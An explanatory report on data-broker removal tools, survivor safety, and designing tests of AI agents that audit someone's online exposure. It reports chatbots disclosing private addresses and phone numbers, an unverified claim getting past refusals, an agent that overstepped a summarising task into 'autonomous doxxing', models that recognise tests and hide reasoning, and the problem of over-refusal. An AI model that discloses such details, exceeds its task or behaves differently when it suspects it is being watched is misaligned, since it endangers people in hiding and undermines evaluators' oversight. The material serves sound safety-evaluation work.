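California has gone furthest in making removal easy. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) sends one request to every data broker registered with the state, more than 650 according to the *DROP FAQ* (2026) from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy). Only California residents can use the platform.

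DROP scrambles the details a resident enters, such as a name, email address and phone number. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches, so a broker should learn who made a request only if it already holds that person's data. The broker must then report a result, which can take up to 90 days to appear.

CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains what results other than "Deleted" mean. "Exempted" means the broker found a match but may lawfully keep the data. "Not found" may mean that the broker has no record or that the details didn't match. If an identifier matches several people, the broker keeps the data but must stop selling or sharing it. Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* adds that this opt-out applies to everyone associated with the identifier. If Dana entered a phone number she once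 shared with her former partner, the broker might have to stop selling his data too.

Use has grown quickly. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reports more than 300,000 sign-ups by June. Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026) reports more than 600,000 users by late November, with over 200 deletions each on average.

Brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August, and many started late. According to the compliance company Clym, only 30 per cent were processing them in the first week. By early October, CalPrivacy reported that at least one broker had deleted data about 99 per cent of users, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70 per cent.

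These figures come from the brokers. Tobin's *The Fine Print* (2026) points out that "deleted" can be an accurate status even if the broker keeps exempt data and backup copies, and that independent audits don't start until 2028. Recent problems with broker registration are a reason to want the audits sooner. In September, CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warned that the agency had found brokers giving false details in their registrations, which carries a fine of $200 a day. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a $36,400 fine for a Virginia broker accused of not registering on time.

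For Dana, the exemption for publicly available information is a bigger problem than false reports. If a people-search site took her address from a property record, the site may be allowed to keep it. DROP could delete hundreds of marketing profiles and leave the one listing her former partner needs to find her. DROP is still worth a few minutes of her time, but the agent should check the dangerous listings itself instead of relying on the count.

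From January 2027, when a company that isn't a broker receives a deletion request in California, it must delete data it obtained from third parties as well as data it collected from the customer (*CalPrivacy's California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026).

### Tests of paid removal services

Companies also sell removal by subscription. In 2024, Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* evaluated seven of these services on 13 people-search sites, with 32 volunteers from California and New York. The 28 volunteers who used a service had 332 listings at the start. All 28 still appeared on some of the sites after four months, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *People-Search Site Removal Services Largely Ineffective* (2024). The services removed about 35 per cent of the profiles on average, compared with 70 per cent for opting out by hand, though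 only four volunteers did the latter.

He, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran a newer and larger test in *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*. ("PII" is personally identifiable information.) They followed 71 people in the United States who each used one of four services for a month. On average, the services reported success for 48.2 per cent of the records they listed for each person. Incogni reported the highest rate, 76.6 per cent, and Kanary the lowest, 23.4 per cent.

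The true rate may be lower, because the researchers counted both "removed" and "not found" as successes. One service, Optery, doesn't distinguish between the two. It logged all its successes within 32 hours and none in the rest of the month, which would make sense if many of those sites never had a record. The participants didn't check the sites themselves. One of the researchers subscribed to all four services and confirmed the removals, but that is a single case.

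The services also confused people with their namesakes. Twenty-five participants reviewed the records and recognised only 41.1 per cent as their own. Another 30.7 per cent belonged to someone else, and participants couldn't tell whose the rest were. At these rates, about 29 records in a list of 70 would be Dana's and 21 would be other people's. Most participants were students, who may have left fewer records than older people, so an older customer might get a better match. Even so, these errors are a strong reason for an agent not to send requests about unresolved findings.

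Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of an AI agent that drafts requests for its user to approve. Such an agent might be as successful as the manual method and as fast as a service, but that is a guess.

Removing an address from only some sites protects a person less than the success rate suggests. If 13 sites show Dana's address and each removal independently has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of clearing all 13 is 0.7¹³, or about 1 per cent. The true chance is probably higher, because related sites often share data and the removals wouldn't be independent. A man who finds nothing on one or two sites may give up, but an agent searching on his behalf would try them all.

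These studies count listings but don't measure harm, and no one has followed people after an audit to see whether fewer stalkers found them. There is better evidence that audits help people learn what to change. Some of Chen and colleagues' volunteers stopped posting on platforms that had exposed them and unlinked accounts that led to one another. Such changes may protect Dana more than deleting old records does, because she can still keep many facts about her new life offline.

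### When removal could alert an abuser

For someone who lives with an abuser, or has only recently left, removal can be the most dangerous part of the audit. The Safety Net project at the National Network to End Domestic Violence, an American coalition of survivor organisations, advises survivors who suspect monitoring to use a device the abuser can't reach. It also warns that the abuser may become more dangerous when he notices he is losing access or control. Women's Aid, an English charity, similarly warns that clearing all browsing history at once can look suspicious.

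The same caution applies to listings and accounts. A man who has set up alerts about his victim, as James Florence did, might learn from a sudden deletion that she has started to hide. Removing photographs from a shared album or changing a shared password would be even easier to notice. An agent should ask who might notice each change before it sends anything.

Some of the helpful tools send messages that an abuser could read. Google's alerts go to the user's account. DROP asks people to verify contact details, and a user who loses the code for her request can recover it by email. CalPrivacy tells users never to share this code because anyone who has it can view and edit the request. A partner who reads her email might be able to get the code. She would do better to set up a safe email account first and leave out any old address he can still open, even if some brokers then fail to find her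 records.

If Dana still lived with him, removing her home address would not protect her from him. The important findings would be signs that she planned to leave, such as an application for a job in another town. She could look for these with an advocate, on the advocate's computer, and wait to remove the listings until she had moved. The agent can suggest this to every user who mentions a partner, because it does no harm to those who don't need it.

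If her former partner posted her address, removing the post could destroy evidence she may need. Before requesting removal, she or her advocate should save a dated copy where he can't find it.

After a move, keeping the new address out of records is easier than removing it later. Many American states have address confidentiality programmes for survivors. California's Safe at Home programme provides a substitute postal address that state and local agencies accept. An agent should mention such a programme before Dana registers to vote or updates her driving licence, since her address may pass from those records into new listings.

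### Rechecking and deleting the working file

Removed profiles can come back. In an online discussion of the *Consumer Reports* test, one of its authors said that limits on time and money had partly prevented a later check for new profiles. The author had seen profiles return, but mostly not during the test. A recheck after a month would catch unanswered requests, and another after three months would allow for DROP's 90 days. Dana should also search again after anything that creates new records, such as a move or a marriage.

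To compare the results, the agent needs a record of the first audit. Keeping all 70 findings would make this easy, but the file could help Dana's former partner find her. Keeping nothing would mean starting again each time. A compromise is to keep the page links, the dates and the status of each request, but not the addresses or the inferences. Since a link can still lead to an address, Dana should keep this list herself, on a device her former partner can't open, and give it to the agent when she wants a recheck.

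The agent can then delete the rest, including downloaded pages, drafts, saved memories and anything it passed to other agents. It may not be able to delete the conversation from the company's servers, where logs can remain for weeks or longer. Before the search begins, it should tell Dana what will remain and for how long, so she can decide whether to run it.

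## Testing how agents handle these requests

A developer can write a release rule and add an identity check and still not know what the agent will do when someone asks about Dana. The public tests so far give only a rough idea. Some chatbots hand out home addresses and others refuse, but hardly any of the tests include a person asking about herself, so an agent that refused every request would have passed nearly all of them.

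### Thirty-three names and one question

In December 2025, reporters at Futurism gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. According to Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Grok immediately gave correct, current home addresses for ten of them, old addresses for seven more and workplaces for another four. In about a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often several with similar names. It refused outright once. It also provided phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses that the reporters had not requested.

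Ten out of 33 is 30 per cent. With so few names, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from 17 to 47 per cent, and that assumes the reporters picked the names at random. The result is imprecise, but it still shows that Grok offered private people very little protection from a stranger.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests, which is clearly the right response to a stranger. But the reporters never posed as the people they were looking up, so we can't tell from the test whether those three would have refused a former partner who did, or whether they would have helped Dana. On this evidence, only Grok was likely to tell her that her address was online.

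Futurism ran a second test that week with questions that were openly about stalking. Grok complied, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI resisted. Dupré points out that real stalkers are unlikely to describe themselves that way.

*Dear Chatbots*, an article for EPIC (Sherman, 2026), describes a smaller comparison. Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could give him someone's home address, and all four declined. He had not named anyone, so the refusals are little evidence of what they would do with a name. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might look. Gemini named particular people-search sites. ChatGPT described the kinds of places where addresses appear and named sites only when he asked for them, which Sherman considers slightly better because it adds a step.

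ChatGPT also invited Sherman to explain his goal so that it could help appropriately, but he didn't. The test would have been more informative if he had given a true explanation in one conversation and a false one in another.

Nobody seems to have repeated either test on the models of late 2026, and the later evidence is mostly anecdotal. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter asked chatbots about himself and got an old address and an old phone number. Kanary reported in July that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still refused when asked bluntly where someone lives, although in its test, which involved one employee, a claim made without proof was enough to get past the refusals.

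A test built around names would miss a case like one from November, in which none of the callers had asked about the person whose number they were given. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that a Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because the two chatbots had given out his personal number as the contact for pharmacies and other businesses.

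### What developers publish

Developers run much larger tests and summarise them in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 covers tests with harmful requests and with legitimate but sensitive ones, in 16 policy areas and seven languages.

| Setting | Harmful requests answered harmlessly | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
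| Model alone | 96.65% | 0.59% |
| With the consumer app's instructions | 99.20% | 1.54% |

The app's instructions removed about three quarters of the harmful answers and more than doubled the needless refusals. Both error rates are low, and the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July, also reports very few needless refusals. But the two rates were measured on different sets of requests, which Anthropic's staff could sort by reading them. They could not sort a request for everything online about Dana Reyes this way, because the set it belongs in depends on whether she or her former partner sent it.

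Anthropic also has a test for tracking and surveillance, which it substantially revised for Sonnet 5. Policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics. Another Claude model plays that user over several turns, and a grader judges whether Sonnet 5 behaved appropriately throughout. In the consumer app, Sonnet 5 did at least as well as its predecessor in every category of these longer tests. In one surveillance conversation, it drew up a scheme for classifying people but declined to apply it to social media posts. But the simulated users are trying to steer the model towards harm, so the test doesn't measure how it would treat an honest person who wanted the same search.

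OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes agent tests that score the actions a model takes as well as its final response. In some of the test conversations, a dangerous intention becomes clear only over several messages. OpenAI picked many of the conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, so the error rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

Both companies ran their main tests on the model without the finished product's safeguards. That is a reasonable way to find faults in the model, but Dana's former partner would be using the product, with whatever identity checks, filters and monitoring the company has added.

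A company's chatbot can behave very differently in its consumer app than through its programming interface. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) made 420 multi-turn attempts to get harmful content from four companies' chatbots, covering six kinds of harm named in a Canadian bill. ChatGPT produced the content in 62 per cent of attempts through its programming interface and 38 per cent in the consumer app. The app often served a different model, so the researchers couldn't tell whether its extra safeguards explained the drop. Gemini produced the content in 62 per cent of attempts through its programming interface and 67 per cent in its app.

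Steel and colleagues chose not to measure over-refusal. They argue that competition already discourages it, because users leave a product that refuses too much, whereas a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone. That is a reasonable priority for a general audit, but it works less well for exposure audits, because a frightened woman who is refused help on a borrowed phone may not be counted as a lost customer either. Meta AI did best among the consumer apps, at 5 per cent, because a filter blocked requests before the model could answer. Without a measure of over-refusal, it is unclear what else the filter blocks.

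### Benchmarks for parts of the problem

Researchers have built benchmarks, standard tests that anyone can run on a model, for several skills an agent needs to handle these requests. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) wrote 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look like dangerous requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A model that refuses the safe prompts is probably reacting to a word such as "kill". Some of the prompts concern privacy, but the safe versions ask about public figures or fictional characters, so the right answer depends on who the subject is and never on who is asking.

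OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, extends the idea to some 80,000 prompts, and other researchers have used it to test claims about the requester. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) added unverifiable claims of legal authority to the start of OR-Bench prompts and found that four small open models refused more often. The effect was much weaker in German than in French. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), apparently a later version of the study, counts refusals out of 200 for each combination of model, topic and opening words. This design keeps the task the same while changing the claim, but a full paired test would also include a requester whose authority the model has some reason to believe.

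Benchmarks for user-specific safety give the model information about the user or the setting directly. U-SafeBench, by Yeonjun In and colleagues (2025), provides a profile of the user, such as a medical condition, and then a request that would be safe for most people but not for this user. CASE-Bench, by Sun and colleagues (2025), uses terms from contextual integrity to describe the setting of each request, including who receives the information and under what conditions. To score well on either, a model must recognize that the same request can be safe in one case and dangerous in another. But it can assume the description is true, so an agent that scored well could still give Dana's address to a man who convincingly claimed to be Dana.

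Work on contextual privacy mostly tests what agents do with information they already hold. PrivacyLens, by Shao and colleagues (2024), has an agent write a message or post for a user whose files contain someone's secrets. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about a quarter of cases, even with instructions to protect privacy. AgentDAM (2025) checks whether a web agent uses personal details that its task doesn't need. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent that was asked for some emails passed them on without removing its owner's sensitive details. An agent could leak nothing in these tests and still find a stranger's address on request.

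AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), comes closer to a search, with 110 malicious tasks that require several steps with tools. It scores whether the agent refuses and whether it completes the tasks competently. However, the tasks are openly malicious, unlike most requests for an exposure audit.

There is no shared test of the search itself either. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, found that one of the most complete agent systems for OSINT came without a reusable benchmark. The review also cautions that good performance under benign conditions does not show that a system is reliable when someone is trying to deceive it.

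### Changing the evidence

Suppose a tester sends an agent the same message 400 times and notes privately that Dana wrote 200 of the copies and her former partner the other 200. The agent can't read the notes. Its answers vary a little because models choose their words partly at random, but identical inputs produce the same distribution of answers:

P(answer | message, sent by Dana) = P(answer | message, sent by her former partner)

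If an agent has the same evidence about two groups of users, any difference in how it treats them is due to chance. A paired test checks whether the agent can tell people apart by giving it the same task twice and changing only the evidence about who is asking.

| Evidence | What the agent receives | What it should release |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A result from an identity check, tied to this Dana Reyes | The full report |
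| Claimed | "This is me", with nothing to support it | Removal advice or a masked report |
| Absent | The request alone | The same as for a claim |
| Contradictory | "This is me", after an earlier complaint that Dana had left him | Removal advice and information about support services |

The last column shows one possible policy, based on the release rule for moderately harmful details. A developer with a stricter policy could use the same four conditions and change what counts as a pass.

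Comparing the second and third rows shows how much an agent relies on a claim that anyone can make. If it gives full reports to 60 per cent of the people who say "this is me" and 10 per cent of those who say nothing, making the claim raises an attacker's chance of getting a full report by 50 percentage points. It would also be a fault if the claim made the agent less likely to help. Campbell and colleagues found models that refused more often when honest students explained themselves, and an agent like that would penalise Dana for being open.

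In the verified condition, the verification result should reach the agent through a channel the user can't write to. As a control, the user should type an imitation of that result in some runs, and the agent should treat it as another unverified claim.

If Dana can offer only a claim, her former partner can make the same one, and no amount of training will let an agent treat them differently. The test should therefore record what help unverified people get, as well as whether they get the full report. An agent that gives all of them sound removal advice helps Dana much more than one that turns them away, and puts her at no greater risk.

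### Requesters, planted pages and split requests

A good test would include requests from people other than Dana and her former partner. It needs a stranger who knows only her name and an advocate whose permission Dana has confirmed. A request from a process server with a case number would show whether the agent can help get the papers served without revealing Dana's address. The dentist who shares Dana's name should pass the identity check with her own passport and then ask for everything about Dana Reyes. The agent fails if it sends the dentist the other Dana's details.

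Cases where a partner reads Dana's email or stands beside her while she passes a check belong in a separate table, because the agent receives the same evidence as it would from Dana alone. These cases test the check and how the agent delivers the report, so counting them against the agent's judgement would be unfair.

Testers can invent the subjects and plant pages about them in a closed copy of the web. The pages might include a current address, two old ones, a workplace, a harmless conference talk and several details that reveal the subject's routine only when combined. Some pages should be about a different person with the same name. Because the testers wrote every page, they know what there is to find.

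*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a useful precedent, tests whether a personal agent stays loyal to its user on a platform with competing aims, such as collecting the user's data. It changes only one pressure at a time, so a change in the agent's behaviour can be traced to that pressure. All its users are synthetic, and their personal details are fictional markers, including US social security numbers that begin with 9, which the government has never issued. Planted addresses should likewise not belong to real buildings, in case one leaks from the test.

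For many requests, testers should also include versions that take several turns. In the first version, the user asks for the whole report at once. In the second, he asks for the town in his second message and the employer in his fifth, with ordinary conversation in between. In the third, he spreads the same questions over separate conversations. Testers should add up everything he has learned by the end. If the agent has no memory of earlier conversations, it can't detect the pattern, so a failure in the third version suggests a problem with the company's monitoring.

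An agent's searches need a separate score from its final answer. An agent might look up Dana's address, read it and then decline to share it. The answer doesn't reveal the address, but the agent has already sent her name to a search company and may have left her address in a log that her former partner could open. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes an agent that went beyond its task without any hostile request. A user asked it to summarise a data file. When the website didn't provide the file, the agent tried archives and other routes, explored the rest of the site and attempted to fetch a résumé. The paper calls this "autonomous doxxing". A grader who read only the final summary could miss this behaviour.

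For each run, testers could record whether the agent searched before it had evidence of who was asking, which protected pages it opened, whether it tried to bypass a block, and what information it saved or passed to other tools.

### Help, unsafe help and the gap

Three numbers summarise most of the results:

help rate = verified subjects who receive the findings they need ÷ all verified subjects

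unsafe-help rate = other requesters who receive a protected detail ÷ all other requesters

gap = help rate − unsafe-help rate

Neither rate fits the advocate or the process server well, because each may be entitled to part of a report. Testers should score them separately.

| Agent | Help rate | Unsafe-help rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Always helps | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
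| Helps half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Helps anyone who says "this is me", when every impostor says it | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Usually follows the identity check | 85% | 5% | 80 points |

The first agent would get full marks on a test that counts only unsafe answers, and the second would score higher than the first on a test that counts only refusals. Both score zero when measured by the gap. The impostors in a test have to lie about who they are. If none of them claimed to be the subject, the fourth agent would score a perfect 100 points, but it would lose them all once attackers learned to make that claim.

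Testers should publish both rates, not just the gap between them, so that readers can apply their own estimate of the harm. One agent might help 90 per cent of subjects and 10 per cent of other requesters, while a second helps 80 per cent of subjects and no one else. Both have a gap of 80 points. In the invented population of 900 subjects and 20 hostile requesters, the first agent makes 810 good releases and two bad ones, while the second makes 720 good ones and no bad ones. If each good release counts as one unit of benefit and a bad release does ten times as much harm, the first agent has the higher net benefit, 790 to 720. If a bad release does 100 times as much harm, the second agent does better, 720 to 610.

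All three numbers treat every unsafe answer alike, although a list of old addresses is much less dangerous than a new one. Weighting each detail by its sensitivity corrects this:

weighted disclosure = total weight of the details revealed ÷ total weight of the details available

Suppose the planted pages contain a conference talk (weight 0), an old address (1), a relative's name (2), an employer (6) and a current address (10), for a total weight of 19. An agent that reveals the talk, the old address and the relative's name scores 3 ÷ 19, or 16 per cent. An agent that reveals only the current address scores 10 ÷ 19, or 53 per cent, even though it reveals fewer facts.

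The weights are hard to choose. Chen and colleagues' survey is a poor source for them because its participants ranked kinds of information and didn't judge how many harmless facts equal one dangerous fact. If testers added up the survey's ratings, three published talks would outweigh a home address.

*PrivacyEvalClaw* (2026), a tool for auditing privacy leaks, gives each response one of five grades, from "none" to "critical", instead of adding up scores. The critical grade covers data such as passwords, financial credentials, medical records and identity documents. That order suits identity theft, but for someone in hiding, a current address belongs at the top. Testers should therefore set the weights or grades to match the threat being simulated, before anyone sees the results.

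Weighted disclosure also measures only what an agent reveals about the subject. When reporters asked Grok about one person and it gave details of others with similar names, it exposed those others but not the subject. Testers need a separate count of details about relatives, namesakes and other bystanders.

### What two hundred runs can show

Suppose an agent gives unsafe help in 10 of 200 runs. The observed rate is 5 per cent, but another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, allows for this. Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

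[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 2.7 to 9.0 per cent, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half the observed rate to nearly twice it.

Rankings of agents with similar results are unreliable with only 200 runs each. If one agent gives unsafe help in 10 of 200 runs and another in 4 of 200, the second looks more than twice as safe. But the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about −0.6 to 6.6 percentage points, so they may be equally safe. A large difference is easier to establish. If an agent helps 170 of 200 verified subjects and 10 of 200 other people, the difference between the two rates is 80 points, with an interval of roughly 74 to 86.

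A perfect score on 200 independent runs can't rule out an unsafe rate of about 1.5 per cent. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, if 20,000 hostile people used the agent in a year, about 300 would get a report they should not have. To rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

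These figures are valid only if the runs are independent, which they rarely are. If the 200 runs cover only 20 invented subjects, ten times each, an agent that mishandles one subject because her name is unusual will probably do so repeatedly. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per subject and ρ measures how alike those runs are. If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 200 runs give about as much information as 54 independent ones. The interval around 5 per cent then widens to between 1.6 and 14 per cent. A developer would learn far more from 200 different subjects with one pair of runs each than from repeated runs on 20 subjects.

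Repeated runs do have one good use, which is to test an agent against someone who can keep trying. Dana's former partner could do this, and he would need the agent to fail only once. In OpenAI's tests against persistent attackers, a model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 5 per cent unsafe rate would have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of failing at least once in 20 attempts.

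### Errors by the grader

Someone or something has to decide which answers were unsafe. Researchers often use another model for this, because reading thousands of long search records by hand is slow, and its mistakes can swamp the result when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose 4 of 200 answers are truly unsafe, and the grader catches 90 per cent of unsafe answers but wrongly flags 3 per cent of safe ones. It will flag, on average:

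4 × 0.90 + 196 × 0.03 = 9.5 answers

The reported failure rate can be almost 5 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent, with most of the flagged answers being false alarms. People should read every flagged answer, and should also read a random sample of the others to find failures the grader missed.

Planted pages make grading easier because a program can search each answer for the invented address. But the program will miss answers that describe the street without naming it or reveal someone's routine that the agent inferred, so a model or a person still has to check for those.

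Graders also make mistakes by applying rules that ignore who is asking. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026), which trains models to follow chosen safety policies, includes a sample privacy rule that requires the AI to refuse requests to find someone's address. A grader using that rule would mark an agent down for showing Dana her own listing. *PrivacyEvalClaw* has a label for partial refusals that still contain privacy-risky details or hints. A masked report could easily receive that label, even though such a report may be the right answer for an unverified requester.

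Grading in two stages would be safer. In the first, the grader lists which planted details an answer reveals, without knowing who asked. In the second, a fixed table determines whether each detail was appropriate to reveal to that requester. The grader then can't excuse a disclosure because the requester sounded frightened, and anyone who disagrees with the policy can change the table without regrading the answers.

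### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned this suspicion much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour had so far been modest. OpenAI lists the same problem among the limits of its September tests, and warns that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

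An agent may recognize that a paired test is a test. An invented woman with exactly 12 web pages, no old photographs and a social security number that no real person could have doesn't look like someone who has lived online for 20 years. If the agent then becomes more cautious in every condition, both rates fall and the gap between them may barely change. If it becomes more cautious only with suspicious requesters, the unsafe-help rate falls and the gap grows, which makes the agent look safer than it is.

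Testers can read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, then compare runs with those signs to runs without them. This will catch only some cases. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so a model may notice the test without mentioning it.

Dead links, misspelt names and accounts abandoned years ago help make the invented people more realistic. Before the test, reviewers could try to pick out the invented profiles from a set that also includes real ones. If they can do it easily, the model probably can too. A small group of real, consenting subjects would provide another check, but only a rough one. Even with no unsafe answers among 20 subjects, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.

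### Using real people

Using real people makes a test more convincing but exposes them to the harm it studies. Harrison Dupré doesn't state whether the 33 people in the Grok test had agreed to it. The test has a strong defence because Futurism censored the screenshots it published and the results alerted the public to a serious fault. But typing someone's name into a chatbot reveals to the company that somebody is looking for that person, and the reporters saw dozens of people's details in the answers.

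Consent solves only part of this problem. Chen and colleagues obtained it from everyone they profiled, but Grok's answers also included volunteers' relatives and namesakes, and a volunteer can't consent for them. Researchers can limit the harm by having volunteers supply a list of true facts in advance. A program then checks each answer against the list, records which items appeared and discards the rest before anyone reads it. Volunteers should see their own results first and be able to withdraw them. In return for taking part, they get a free audit of their own exposure.

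People who are hiding from someone should not be subjects in the hostile half of the test, even if they volunteer, because a single leaked log could reveal where they live. Researchers can instead ask advocates to help create fictional survivors and to check whether the agent's advice would be safe to follow.

The hostile half also requires lying to a company's product. Falsely claiming to be a consenting colleague does little harm, but submitting a forged passport to a live identity check could be a crime, and it would test the company running the check more than the agent. Researchers can instead work with the agent's developer to simulate the result of the check.

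Publishing the exact wording that got past an agent's safeguards would let other researchers repeat the test, but a stalker could also use it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rates, conditions and scoring rules, and share the wording only with the developer and researchers who agree to protect it. Outsiders then can't fully check the result, so a second team should run the test independently before a developer relies on the result.
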